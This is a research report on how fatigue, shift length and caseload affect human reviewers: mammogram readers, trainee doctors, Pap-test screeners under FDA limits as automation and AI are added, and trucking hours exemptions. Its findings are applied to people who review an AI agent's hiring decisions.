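In England, two qualified readers examine each woman's screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast), working through batches of about 35 women. If readers become less vigilant over a batch, the women at the end are at a disadvantage because both readers reach them late. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy in which the second reader goes through the batch backwards, so that each woman near either end gets at least one fresh reader. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1.19 million women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers.

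The remedy made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when they examined the cases in opposite orders and 0.87 per cent when they used the same order. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of that size. There seems to have been little decline to prevent, since a reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first. Readers did recall fewer women for further tests as they went on, from 6.4 per cent at the first case to 4.6 per cent at the 40th.

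The trial had some weaknesses. About 13 per cent of the women in the opposite-order group did not get the reading order the software assigned. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, though the other 16 centres showed no benefit from the opposite order either. A batch also takes only 20 to 30 minutes, whereas the decline in performance seen in laboratory studies usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully.

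The 2024 study addressed this last problem by using the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. At the median of 36 seconds per woman, 200 cases take two hours. The readers sped up from an average of 74 seconds per case at the start to 55 at the end, and their recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening services should let experts choose the length of their own sessions, up to several runs of 200 cases.

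That goes a little beyond the data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. This compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4 per cent over 100 cases, and the lower end of the interval gives a fall of about a fifth over 200. Researchers analysed 148 radiologists' readings of 610,104 women in the Norwegian screening programme. Over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers found fell by about 5 per cent and false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The two estimates are close, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the Norwegian result as partly at odds with theirs. The figures fit a small decline in both countries, but they are also consistent with no decline in England.

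They explain the pattern as a change in willingness to raise an alarm, with no loss of ability. English readers recall women on slight suspicion, and only about one in five of those recalled turns out to have cancer. A reader who becomes somewhat stricter therefore mostly drops false alarms. A reviewer who refuses one proposal in a hundred doesn't have as many false alarms to drop, so if she becomes stricter about what counts as a reason to refuse, she will probably approve some proposals she should have refused.

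### Why skilled readers may hold up better

The signal in the clock test lasted only a moment and the observer could not slow the clock down, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided. Mammogram readers in England could also choose when to rest. Skill probably helps too, because experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, and therefore lose less than a novice would by shortening the search.

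Motivation also differs, because laboratory volunteers know that nobody dies if they miss a target. Several studies have found that radiologists perform differently in experiments and in the clinic. The psychologist Peter Hancock even argues that the conditions of vigilance experiments cause the decline in performance that the experiments measure.

The English screening system also checks its readers. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test and compare their results with their colleagues'. Screening centres review the cancers found between screening rounds. In the 2024 data, about a fifth of all recorded cancers were found through symptoms in the three years after screening. Some of these had developed after the screening, but readers could learn from the ones they had missed.

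A recruitment agency could give its reviewer some of these conditions by letting her keep each file open as long as she needs and take breaks when she likes. But a screen that opens the next file automatically, or a bonus for every hundred decisions, takes away much of her control over the pace. Mammogram readers' good performance is therefore weak support for long sessions in a job where the software or the pay sets the speed.

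### Less time for each item

A study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport suggests that long sessions impair detection more when images arrive quickly. One group worked the usual 20 minutes, while the other chose when to stop, up to a limit of one hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated weapons. But detection declined over the session when images arrived at a high rate, with little sign of a decline at low and medium rates.

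Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, studied how time pressure affects a single decision. They asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to judge whether white blood cells were cancerous, with five seconds per cell in some blocks and one second in others. One second was about the median time that three expert raters had needed. The researchers then fitted a diffusion decision model to the answers. In this model, a viewer gathers noisy evidence from the image until the total reaches one of two boundaries, "cancer" or "not cancer". Moving the boundaries closer together makes decisions faster, but random noise then carries the total over the wrong boundary more often.

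Under the one-second deadline, pathologists and students both moved their boundaries closer together. The pathologists were generally still better at telling the cells apart, but their training didn't keep them from becoming less careful. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to job applications, because judging one cell is much simpler than reading an application and nobody reviews files at one per second. The mechanism probably does carry over, because a reviewer with a long queue also has to decide when she has seen enough. Trueblood and colleagues chose the question partly because studies of Pap-test screening had found a similar trade-off in working laboratories.

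### Hours awake

Going a long time without sleep clearly impairs people's performance on tests. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. That drop would move an average performer to about the seventh percentile of rested people. The effect was smaller in trainee doctors than in other people.

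Hospitals are a natural place to study long shifts because trainee doctors have often worked for 24 hours or more at a stretch. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned first-year doctors (interns) in two Boston intensive care units to one of two schedules. The traditional schedule had shifts of up to 34 hours and working weeks of about 80 hours. The new one limited shifts to about 16 hours and weeks to about 63. Physician observers followed the interns day and night, and two other physicians, who did not know which schedule an intern had worked, classified each suspected error.

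Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, which had shorter shifts. Serious diagnostic errors, the kind most like a reviewer's mistakes, were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule. The hospital made the shorter shifts possible by using four interns instead of three. This kept each intern's daily number of patients about the same, so the trial tested shorter hours at a steady caseload.

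In 2011 the body that accredits American training programmes limited first-year doctors to 16 hours at a stretch, but set no firm limit on their workload and provided no money for more staff. Two larger trials compared programmes that kept the limits on hours (standard rules) with programmes that could schedule longer shifts (flexible rules). In the FIRST trial, which covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients, 9.1 per cent of patients died or had serious complications under flexible rules and 9.0 per cent under standard rules. In iCOMPARE, which covered 63 internal-medicine programmes, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6 to 12.5 per cent under flexible rules and from 12.7 to 12.2 under standard rules.

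FIRST and iCOMPARE were both non-inferiority trials, which test whether a change makes outcomes worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. In iCOMPARE, the margin was one percentage point and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.93 points. The flexible rules therefore passed, but the result does not rule out almost one additional death per hundred patients. After FIRST, the accrediting body again allowed first-year doctors to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours.

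Death rates are also an imprecise measure of how well one tired person works. In the Boston trial, someone caught about half of the serious errors that interns made on the traditional schedule before they reached the patient. A reviewer who gives the final approval may have nobody to catch her errors, so the trials that counted errors are more relevant to her than the ones that counted deaths. Shorter shifts also have a drawback. In FIRST, 46 per cent of the trainees under standard rules reported handing over patients with unresolved problems, compared with 32 per cent under flexible rules.

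*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. The randomised trials showed no significant effect on patient deaths. In pooled studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, the odds of death were 16 per cent lower with the shorter shifts. This benefit is doubtful because many of the studies compared hospitals before and after a reform, and treatment may have improved over that time for other reasons. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that ran for more than five years, the apparent benefit of shorter shifts in general disappeared for non-surgical patients. The benefit to doctors looks more solid. One study in the review found that first-year doctors had 24 per cent fewer car crashes and 18 per cent fewer lapses of attention after the 2011 shift limits.

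### Shorter shifts, more patients

In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) expected to confirm the Boston result, but doctors in six US children's intensive care units made more serious errors when their shifts were shorter. Each unit used two schedules for eight months each, in random order, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of at most 16 hours. On the shorter schedule, the doctors worked 62 hours a week instead of 68, slept almost four hours more per week and did better in tests of attention. They made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on that schedule, compared with 79.0 on the longer one.

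They also had more patients, an average of 8.8 per doctor instead of 6.7, because this time nobody had added a doctor to keep the load constant. A doctor who divided an hour equally among patients would have had nine minutes for each on the long shifts and less than seven on the short ones. When the shifts became shorter, errors increased in the three units where doctors already had the most patients, but fell by about three quarters in the unit where they had the fewest.

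The extra patients may have cancelled out the benefit of sleep. To test this, the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, but the result depended on how they entered that number. When they treated it as a continuous quantity, the risk of a serious error on the short shifts was 0.54 times the risk on the long ones. When they divided the numbers into four groups, the ratio was 0.74. With three groups it was 1.32, which again made short shifts look more dangerous. The researchers call the model unstable and the finding exploratory.

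Others have reported this result with more confidence. Brigham and Women's Hospital's headline, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers of patients per doctor*, presents an exploratory finding as a conclusion. The French recommendations on intensive-care staffing, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, simply report no difference after adjustment. They also cite a trial of 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules that found no difference in adverse events.

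The adjustment was bound to be fragile. The researchers calculated one average caseload for each unit on each schedule, which gave them only twelve figures from six units and two schedules. They had randomised the order of the schedules but not the caseload, and units with many patients per doctor may also have had weaker supervision or worse handovers, which would themselves cause errors. Caseload was also partly a result of the new schedule, so the researchers were trying to estimate what would have happened if the units had shortened shifts and kept caseloads constant, which most of them did not do. If caseloads had been assigned at random, the other differences between units would have tended to balance out, and the researchers could have compared the error rates directly.

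Even so, the unadjusted result is relevant to any rule that limits only hours. The six units shortened their shifts and the doctors slept more, but patients were not safer overall. Employers can respond to a limit on reviewers' hours in the same way. Suppose the recruitment agency's reviewer checks 180 applications in a twelve-hour shift, with three minutes for each, and a new law limits her to eight hours. If the agency doesn't hire anyone, and she still spends three quarters of her shift on review, she has two minutes for each application. She is less tired at the end of the day, but each candidate gets a third less of her time. The Boston hospital avoided this by adding a fourth intern, the expensive part of its reform, but an hours limit doesn't require employers to add staff.

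### From X-rays to AI output

None of these trials compared an eight-hour day with a twelve-hour one, which is the choice most employers of reviewers would face. The doctors' schedules differed mainly in whether they worked through the night and beyond. For an office worker who goes home after twelve hours and sleeps normally, the large difference in the Boston trial probably overstates how much the agency's longer shift would impair her judgement. If the agency's agents run all night and need approvals at four in the morning, her situation would be much closer to the doctors'.

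Mammogram readers also start without a machine's verdict, whereas the agency's reviewer sees the proposal to reject a candidate before she reads the CV. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. In some blocks of the blood-cell experiment, a red dot warned that the next cell was probably cancerous. Participants knew the warning was right only 65 per cent of the time, but it still made both students and pathologists more likely to answer "cancer". A reviewer with a long queue faces a machine's advice and time pressure together, but the experiment tested the warning and the short deadline in separate blocks, so it can't show whether hurried people rely on the advice more.

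A mammogram reader also examines a fixed set of images, while an AI agent may leave a long record of steps. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. In terms of Wolfe's model, they stop searching early. Reviewers can do this at any hour, so a shorter shift would not prevent it.

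Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. The English data suggest an unexpected reason this could help. After a break, especially a night away from work, readers became more suspicious again and recalled more women. This is a drawback in breast screening, because most of the additional recalls are false alarms, but some renewed suspicion might be useful where reviewers approve nearly everything.

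The agency could test this by randomly assigning its reviewers to eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts and, separately, to one or three minutes per application. Each reviewer could work a few weeks under each of the four combinations. If the agency mixed in test applications with known mistakes in the agent's proposals, it could compare how many mistakes reviewers caught in each combination, and whether long shifts did more harm when reviewers had only one minute per application. Real applications reviewed in one minute would need a second check, so that no candidate lost a job because of the experiment. This would be far easier than the hospital trials, because the agency's software already controls who gets which file and when.

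## What happened when automation doubled a legal limit on caseload?

American law limits how many Pap test slides a person may screen in a day, and regulators have twice had to adapt that limit to automation. In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from a woman's cervix, a laboratory puts them on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist (called a screener below) searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could become cancer. The screener passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. If the screener finds nothing, the laboratory usually reports the test as negative without a second look, so a mistake may go unnoticed at least until the woman's next test.

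### The limit of 100

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by Pap tests that laboratories had wrongly called negative. According to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012), screeners at some of these laboratories examined about 200 or more slides a day, all by hand. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), a pathologist recalled laboratories that paid by the case or set quotas above 200. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, and regulations in the early 1990s limited each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours.

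The number had little scientific basis. Birdsong says that no robust data existed but that a limit was clearly needed. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Gutierrez (2016) attributes the number to expert consensus.

The rule is still better designed than most oversight requirements, because it controls both the daily total and the pace. The limit of 100 slides in 480 minutes works out to 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine only 50, so an employer can't raise the pace by shortening the shift, or the total by lengthening it. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a limit for each screener, based on her performance, and reassess it every six months. States can set stricter limits. California's was 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote, and the New York State Department of Health's *Documentation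 of Increased Workload Limit* lets a laboratory director raise an individual screener's limit to at most 96 gynaecological slides.

### How 100 became 200

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System. Its computer scans each slide and picks 22 small areas, or fields of view, using features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei. The screener looks at those fields and, if they all seem normal, can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If anything looks abnormal, she has to search the whole slide, which is called a full manual review. This is much like reading an AI agent's summary and opening the full record only when something seems wrong.

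The FDA set the limit for the new system at 200 slides a day, based on a manufacturer's trial with eight screeners at four laboratories. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh, who chaired a professional task force on screeners' workload, later reviewed the trial's figures and found that six of the eight had screened for an average of only 4.2 to 6.1 hours a day. The fastest examined about 120 slides in a 4.2-hour day, which was reported as 230 slides a day because the hourly rate had been scaled up to eight hours.

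Screeners at the laboratory with the highest rate worked an average of 4.5 hours a day, and their output extrapolated to eight hours was 204 slides. At another laboratory, screeners worked 7.8 hours and the extrapolated figure was 109. Without the extrapolation, screeners averaged about 115 slides a day at the first laboratory and 106 at the second, so the scaling alone made the first group look almost twice as productive. This doesn't prove that the faster group would have slowed down over a full day, since the laboratories differed in other ways, but no screener in the trial achieved the high eight-hour rates.

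A second device, the FocalPoint GS, went through the same process in 2008. None of the screeners whose data the manufacturer reported worked more than five hours a day. The fastest screener's extrapolated rate was 172 slides, and the FDA set the limit at 170.

Scaling up in this way assumes that a screener works as fast in her eighth hour as in her first and never takes a break. The trials also left out the time needed to check a patient's history and enter the result in the laboratory's computer. Gutierrez adds that the manufacturers recorded each day's hours and slides but not the time spent on each slide. More fundamentally, Birdsong points out that the devices' instructions gave no information on how a screener's accuracy changed with her workload.

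### 2.4 seconds per field

Elsheikh worked out what the limit would mean on an ordinary day:

**time per slide = 8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 200 = 144 seconds**

**time to look = 144 − 48 (handling the slide) − 43 (computer records) = 53 seconds**

**time per field = 53 ÷ 22 = 2.4 seconds**

At 100 slides a day, the same calculation gives 197 seconds for looking, almost nine seconds per field. Doubling the caseload therefore cuts the looking time per slide by nearly three quarters rather than half, because handling and records take 91 seconds per slide however many slides there are. The same applies to any reviewer who has to open files, check names and record decisions, if those tasks take as long per case when the caseload rises.

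The figure of 2.4 seconds per field assumes that the screener works all eight hours without a break. With seven hours of screening and an hour of breaks, she would have 35 seconds per slide, or 1.6 seconds per field. If the laboratory gave the computer work to a clerk, the screener would have 96 seconds per slide in an eight-hour day, or 4.3 seconds per field.

### What happened when screeners sped up

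In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested how speed affects accuracy by asking three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory to work progressively faster. The screeners had 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience and used the ThinPrep imager. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and for the last two weeks they tried to raise that pace by about 15 per cent. The researchers relieved them of all other duties, including the usual checks of patient records. Colleagues then rescreened every slide.

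Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three screeners using the FocalPoint GS. The table compares the first and last phases of both studies, with Levi's results as Elsheikh reports them. "Missed" is the share of abnormal cases that screeners passed as negative.

| Study and phase | Slides per day | Minutes per slide | Full manual review | Found abnormal | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
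| Elsheikh and colleagues, usual pace | 88 | 5.0 | 25.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Elsheikh and colleagues, fastest | 118 | 3.7 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Levi and colleagues, usual pace | 77 | 5.5 | 38% | 15.5% | 1% |
| Levi and colleagues, fastest | 114 | 3.7 | 19% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

In both studies the screeners worked faster by spending less time on each slide and choosing full review less often. They also seem to have become stricter about what counted as abnormal. In the Indianapolis study, the share of borderline findings that tested positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer, rose from 48 to 59 per cent, which suggests that the screeners were passing over less obvious cases. This resembles the shift in mammogram readers' willingness to raise an alarm over long sessions, except that here detected misses also rose.

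The evidence on those misses is weaker than it looks. In Indianapolis they rose from 11 to 21, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues then tripled both numbers, reasoning that rescreening catches only about 30 per cent of errors, and reported a highly significant difference. But multiplying the counts doesn't add observations, so the first p-value is the right one. The increase in Levi's study was statistically significant, though it included only misses of more definite abnormalities.

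The fall in abnormal findings is better supported, with some reservations. The three screeners' totals in Indianapolis add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase, or 8.6 per cent, not 8.3. A standard test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the paper reports one below 0.001. Most of the drop came from one person, whose rate fell from 11.7 to 8.2 per cent as soon as she could work as fast as she thought safe. Because all the screeners went from slow to fast in the same order, the last weeks' patients may also have been healthier.

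A study of six screeners over six to eight weeks is a small basis for national policy. With more time or feedback, they might have learned to work faster without losing accuracy. They also knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful than usual. Elsheikh doubts that many laboratories could run a larger study, because it would take three or four screeners away from regular work for months.

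Imaging itself seems to help at moderate workloads. Elsheikh cites Renshaw's review of earlier studies, which found that workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, screeners using the imager consistently found more high-grade abnormalities, the ones most likely to become cancer. Above 103, that advantage disappeared.

Imaging Technology News reports that an Australian study of 55,164 women also favoured the imager, which led to the detection of 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 than conventional Pap tests. But according to Health Imaging's *British Medical Journal publishes ThinPrep system study*, the imager read a newer type of slide, made from cells first suspended in liquid, while staff read conventional smears by hand. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the imager from that of the slide. The evidence supports using the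 imager at something near the old workload, but not doubling the limit.

### Half a slide

Laboratories were also unsure how to count. If a screener looked at 22 fields and then searched the whole slide, had she examined half a slide, one slide or two? Federal inspectors and the inspectors of the College of American Pathologists used different methods. In July 2010 the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* settled the question with weights:

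**count = 0.5 × slides with fields only + 1 × slides with full review only + 1.5 × slides with both**

The count may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. Suppose a screener examines 100 slides and 20 of them need both kinds of review. The other 80 count as half a slide each and the 20 count as one and a half each, for a total of 70. With the same share of full reviews, she could legally examine 142 slides in a day. With no full reviews, she could examine 200.

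The weights account for the time a full review takes, so they were stricter than a flat limit of 200. But they also give employers a reason to discourage full reviews, because each one uses as much of the daily allowance as two fields-only slides. A laboratory whose screeners fully review 5 per cent of slides can have each of them screen 181 a day, 39 more than if they fully reviewed 20 per cent. Screeners decide when to do a full review, and in both speed studies they did so less often when they were in a hurry.

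The 2010 weights would have done little to restrict the pace in those studies. With the weights applied, the count in Indianapolis rose from about 66 at the usual pace to 83 at the fastest, and in Levi's study it rose from about 67 to 79, all below the limit of 100. Even if an inspector had reduced the Indianapolis limit in proportion to the 6.7 hours a day that the screeners spent screening, it would have been about 84. The fastest pace there was therefore legal, even though the screeners told the researchers they could not keep it up.

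### When the maximum becomes a target

The FDA's 2010 notice warned laboratories never to treat the daily maximum as a performance target or as a screener's expected daily output. Hologic (2021), which now makes the ThinPrep imager, repeats this warning in its instructions. The FDA also complained that supervisors were not setting the individual limits the law required. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that 95 to 99 per cent of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum.

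Elsheikh (2015) reports that some laboratories avoided the word "quota" and instead encouraged screeners to meet individual "productivity expectations". The authorities did not usually treat these as illegal because there was no fixed minimum. In his own experiment, the three screeners set themselves a quota even though the researchers had told them the higher numbers were not one, and two used timers. In interviews afterwards, they said they had thought less about patients and felt guilty about it. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the slide in front of them or two slides earlier. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult cases because it took too long.

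A high daily maximum can also lengthen the working day. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who sat on the task force, told Paxton of rumours that employers had ordered screeners to finish 200 slides before leaving. This would be legal, because the rule sets a minimum time for the slides but no maximum. A slow screener might stay for eleven hours when a fast one would go home after eight. Moriarty knew of nobody who did this.

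In a survey of 31 laboratories and 312 screeners that Elsheikh cites, most laboratories were well below the new limit of 200 slides per screener per day. All the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer, and 88 per cent of the others averaged no more than 120. But the survey reached only about 5 per cent of the workforce and hardly any of the large commercial laboratories, where caseloads are probably highest. Moriarty put the usual gain in productivity from imaging at 30 to 50 per cent. The doubled limit apparently did not double the work in most places, but a 50 per cent gain could still bring a screener to a pace at which accuracy fell in the two experiments.

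The limit was also hard to enforce. Bredt said that every laboratory he found over the limit was surprised, because its staff had compared the daily total with 100 but forgotten to adjust for hours worked. The penalty does give laboratories some reason to comply, since they must rescreen every slide from a day when they exceeded the limit.

### Two proposals for a better limit

In September 2011 the task force, set up by the American Society of Cytopathology, published its recommendations, and several other professional societies endorsed them. It proposed that:

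- screeners spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests, with two paid breaks of 15 minutes and half an hour for lunch in an eight-hour shift;
- a laboratory's average workload be no more than 70 slides per screener per day, using the FDA's weights;
- screeners fully review at least 15 per cent of imaged slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher.

The task force said breaks had to be spent away from the microscope and could not be used for data entry. It also wanted future studies to use the hours people actually spent screening, without extrapolation.

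On its own, an average of 70 would allow 140 fields-only slides, but the minimum for full reviews lowers that total. With full reviews on 15 per cent of slides, the average allows about 107, and with 20 per cent it allows exactly 100. That is close to the workload above which Renshaw no longer saw a benefit from the imager. But 70 is an average for the whole laboratory, so one screener could examine far more if a colleague examined fewer. The task force intended to leave room for that because people differ in speed.

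These were recommendations, and the FDA's limit did not change. At a federal advisory meeting in 2016, Gutierrez presented a different proposal, which would give each screener her own weights instead of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which imply 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes per slide. The imaging system would start with the median times from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey that timed 102 screeners. It would then update them every few weeks from the screener's actual speed and calculate her workload automatically.

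This would have removed much of the confusion over counting and replaced a guess with observed times. But the time a screener takes may be less than she needs. If she skims, her weights would fall, which would allow her more slides. As a partial safeguard, the proposal could keep the weights within a range, such as the 25th to the 75th percentile of the survey. If all screeners were already rushing when timed, though, that range would also be too low.

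### An AI system with the same limit

The FDA kept the fixed weights when it cleared the first AI-based system for Pap tests, Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, in early 2024. Genius photographs the entire slide, and a neural network picks out suspicious cells and groups them in a gallery. The gallery has 30 main images, and the screener can ask for up to 30 more. She must go through the whole gallery before she decides, and if she is still unsure, she examines the glass slide under a microscope.

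The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts a case reviewed with the AI as 0.5, a full manual review as 1 and both as 1.5, and caps the weighted total at 100 over at least eight hours. The limit is therefore again 200 cases if none needs a manual review, as Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) states. The same document tells supervisors to set lower individual limits where necessary. Hologic's product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises that the half weight "increases workload potential".

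Screeners can reach this limit more easily with the AI system than with the old imager. For *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025), Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues had two pairs of screeners and pathologists review 1,500 cases with both systems at a large laboratory in Dallas. The average review took 70 seconds with Genius and 138 with the older imager, including the pathologist's time when a case needed it. At 70 seconds each, 200 cases take just under four hours. Adding Elsheikh's 43 seconds per case for records brings the total to a little over six hours, which leaves time for breaks.

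Accuracy was mixed. Of 87 cases that the laboratory had originally reported as abnormal, the reviewers called 74 abnormal with Genius and 66 with the imager, a difference that could be due to chance. They also called more of the originally negative cases abnormal with Genius. The test used a simulated computer system without the usual clinical information, and two of the eight authors worked for Hologic.

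Screeners took an average of 65 seconds per case, less than a quarter of the 4.8 minutes that count as one slide. If the FDA had based the weight on that time alone, the weight would be much lower and screeners could review about 440 cases a day. The fixed half weight prevents this, but its margin of safety depends on regulators not recalculating it each time a product makes people faster.

The evidence behind the new limit also doesn't show what happens when an employer asks the same person to go faster, which Elsheikh and Levi tested. Hologic timed 12 screeners on 1,994 cases and found almost no relationship between a screener's typical speed and her accuracy. The quickest had a median of 46 seconds and caught 92 per cent of abnormal cases. The slowest took 148 seconds and caught 98 per cent, but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. This compares different people, and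 the quick ones may simply be better at the job. The screeners also weren't working on the study full time, and more than a third of the cases were abnormal, compared with about 6 per cent in Murphy's ordinary sample.

Results from routine use are more encouraging. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, compared the Dallas laboratory's records before and after it adopted Genius in August 2024. The laboratory reviewed about 750 cases a day in both periods, but the average number of daily screeners fell from 10.4 to 8.1, and each screener's daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7. The share of negative results fell from 93.8 to 91.8 per cent, while every category of abnormal result grew slightly. Heavier caseloads went with fewer abnormal findings in the two earlier experiments, so this rise counts against the idea that a larger caseload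 always makes checking worse. A better machine may more than offset the effect of the extra cases.

But the rise in abnormal findings could include false alarms, since Murphy's reviewers also flagged more normal cases with Genius. Weatherhead and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check against. Some screeners had started only in January 2024 and would probably have become faster anyway. The laboratory used the time it saved to review the same number of cases with fewer people, at a time when screeners were hard to find. Its average caseload was less than half the legal limit of 200, so these results don't show how well anyone would screen at that limit.

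## Has automation been used to justify longer shifts or more machines per supervisor?

The FDA let laboratories double a screener's caseload because of a new machine, and transport companies have made similar arguments for longer hours and smaller crews. The companies' requests are easier to trace than most because a company that wants to exceed a legal limit usually has to ask a regulator in public. Regulators have sometimes refused. These requests can't show how common the practice is among employers who don't need permission, including most employers whose staff review the work of AI agents.

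### Thirteen hours of driving in a fifteen-hour day

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates interstate trucking in the United States. Its *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) gives the basic daily limits for drivers of goods vehicles. They may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting any kind of work, and then need ten hours off before they can drive again. They also may not drive once they have been on duty for 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight, depending on the carrier.

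In 2020 Pronto.ai asked FMCSA to allow 13 hours of driving in a 15-hour window. Pronto sold Copilot, a truck driver-assistance system that still needed a driver in charge. It wanted a renewable five-year exemption for trucking companies that used Copilot, according to the Federal Register notice of the application, *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020). Approval would have given trucking companies a reason to buy Copilot even if they had no interest in its safety features.

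The change would have let drivers spend 18 per cent longer at the wheel each day and left them two hours instead of three for loading, paperwork and meals. A 14-hour window plus ten hours off fits a 24-hour day, but a 15-hour window makes the cycle 25 hours, so a driver who used the full allowance would have started work an hour later every day and slept at a different time. Pronto did not ask for relief from the weekly limit, so the maximum working week would have stayed the same.

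Pronto argued that drivers would tire less because Copilot reduced physical and mental strain. A camera system from another company, SmartDrive, would watch for signs of fatigue, alert the driver and send a video to the carrier, which could then intervene. If a driver stopped responding, a feature called "Safe Landing" would try to stop the truck gradually. Drivers would also have to complete a full day of training.

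Only the claim about strain is a reason to think people can safely drive for longer. The cameras and the automatic stop deal with drivers who are already too tired or distracted, and they would be just as useful in an 11-hour day. But the legal test allowed Pronto to count them. Pronto had to show that a longer day with all this equipment would probably be at least as safe as an ordinary day under the existing rules, which don't require the equipment.

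FMCSA received 294 comments against the request and six in favour. Opponents pointed out that there were no agreed safety measures for driver-assistance systems and that Pronto had not supplied the analysis the law requires. Opponents included the Teamsters union, the California Highway Patrol and the Truckload Carriers Association, which represents employers. *FMCSA Denies Request for Longer Workdays for Autonomous-Truck Drivers* (Lockridge, 2020) reports that one objection was that carriers using Pronto's product would gain an unfair advantage. Evidently, not all employers want longer shifts, but if one gets permission, its competitors have a reason to ask too.

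FMCSA refused in September 2020. It found the premise that technology reduces a driver's workload "reasonable on the surface", but neither Pronto nor its supporters had provided data on fatigue and alertness. Pronto had to prove that 13 hours with Copilot would be safe, so the refusal doesn't establish that they would be dangerous. If FMCSA had extrapolated from short shifts, as the FDA did with Pap tests, a few comfortable hours with Copilot might have been enough for approval.

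### A driver and a machine as a team

Two drivers often share a long-distance truck, one sleeping while the other drives, so the truck can run for most of the day and night while each driver stays within the legal limits on driving hours. Jeff Loftus, who headed the technology division of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), said in FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations* that the agency was preparing for companies to replace one of the two drivers with an automated system and then ask for exemptions from those limits.

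Such a request could be stronger than Pronto's. Loftus expected trucks with "Level 4" automation, which drive themselves in limited conditions, such as on certain routes. While those conditions last, nobody has to monitor the truck or take over, so a driver in the berth could in principle sleep as soundly as one whose human partner is at the wheel. But if the conditions end early, for example because it starts to snow and the system can't handle snow, the truck has to park or somebody has to wake the driver. The more often the driver is woken, the less restful the time in the berth is.

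In 2023 FMCSA proposed a simulator study of these teams, partly to help it analyse future requests for relief from the hours rules. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Proposes Study of Autonomous Trucks and Team Drivers* (2023) lists four arrangements:

- a driver rides in the automated truck;
- a driver leads in one truck and an automated truck follows;
- a driver in a truck works with a remote colleague who monitors and controls an automated truck;
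- a remote operator works with an automated truck alone.

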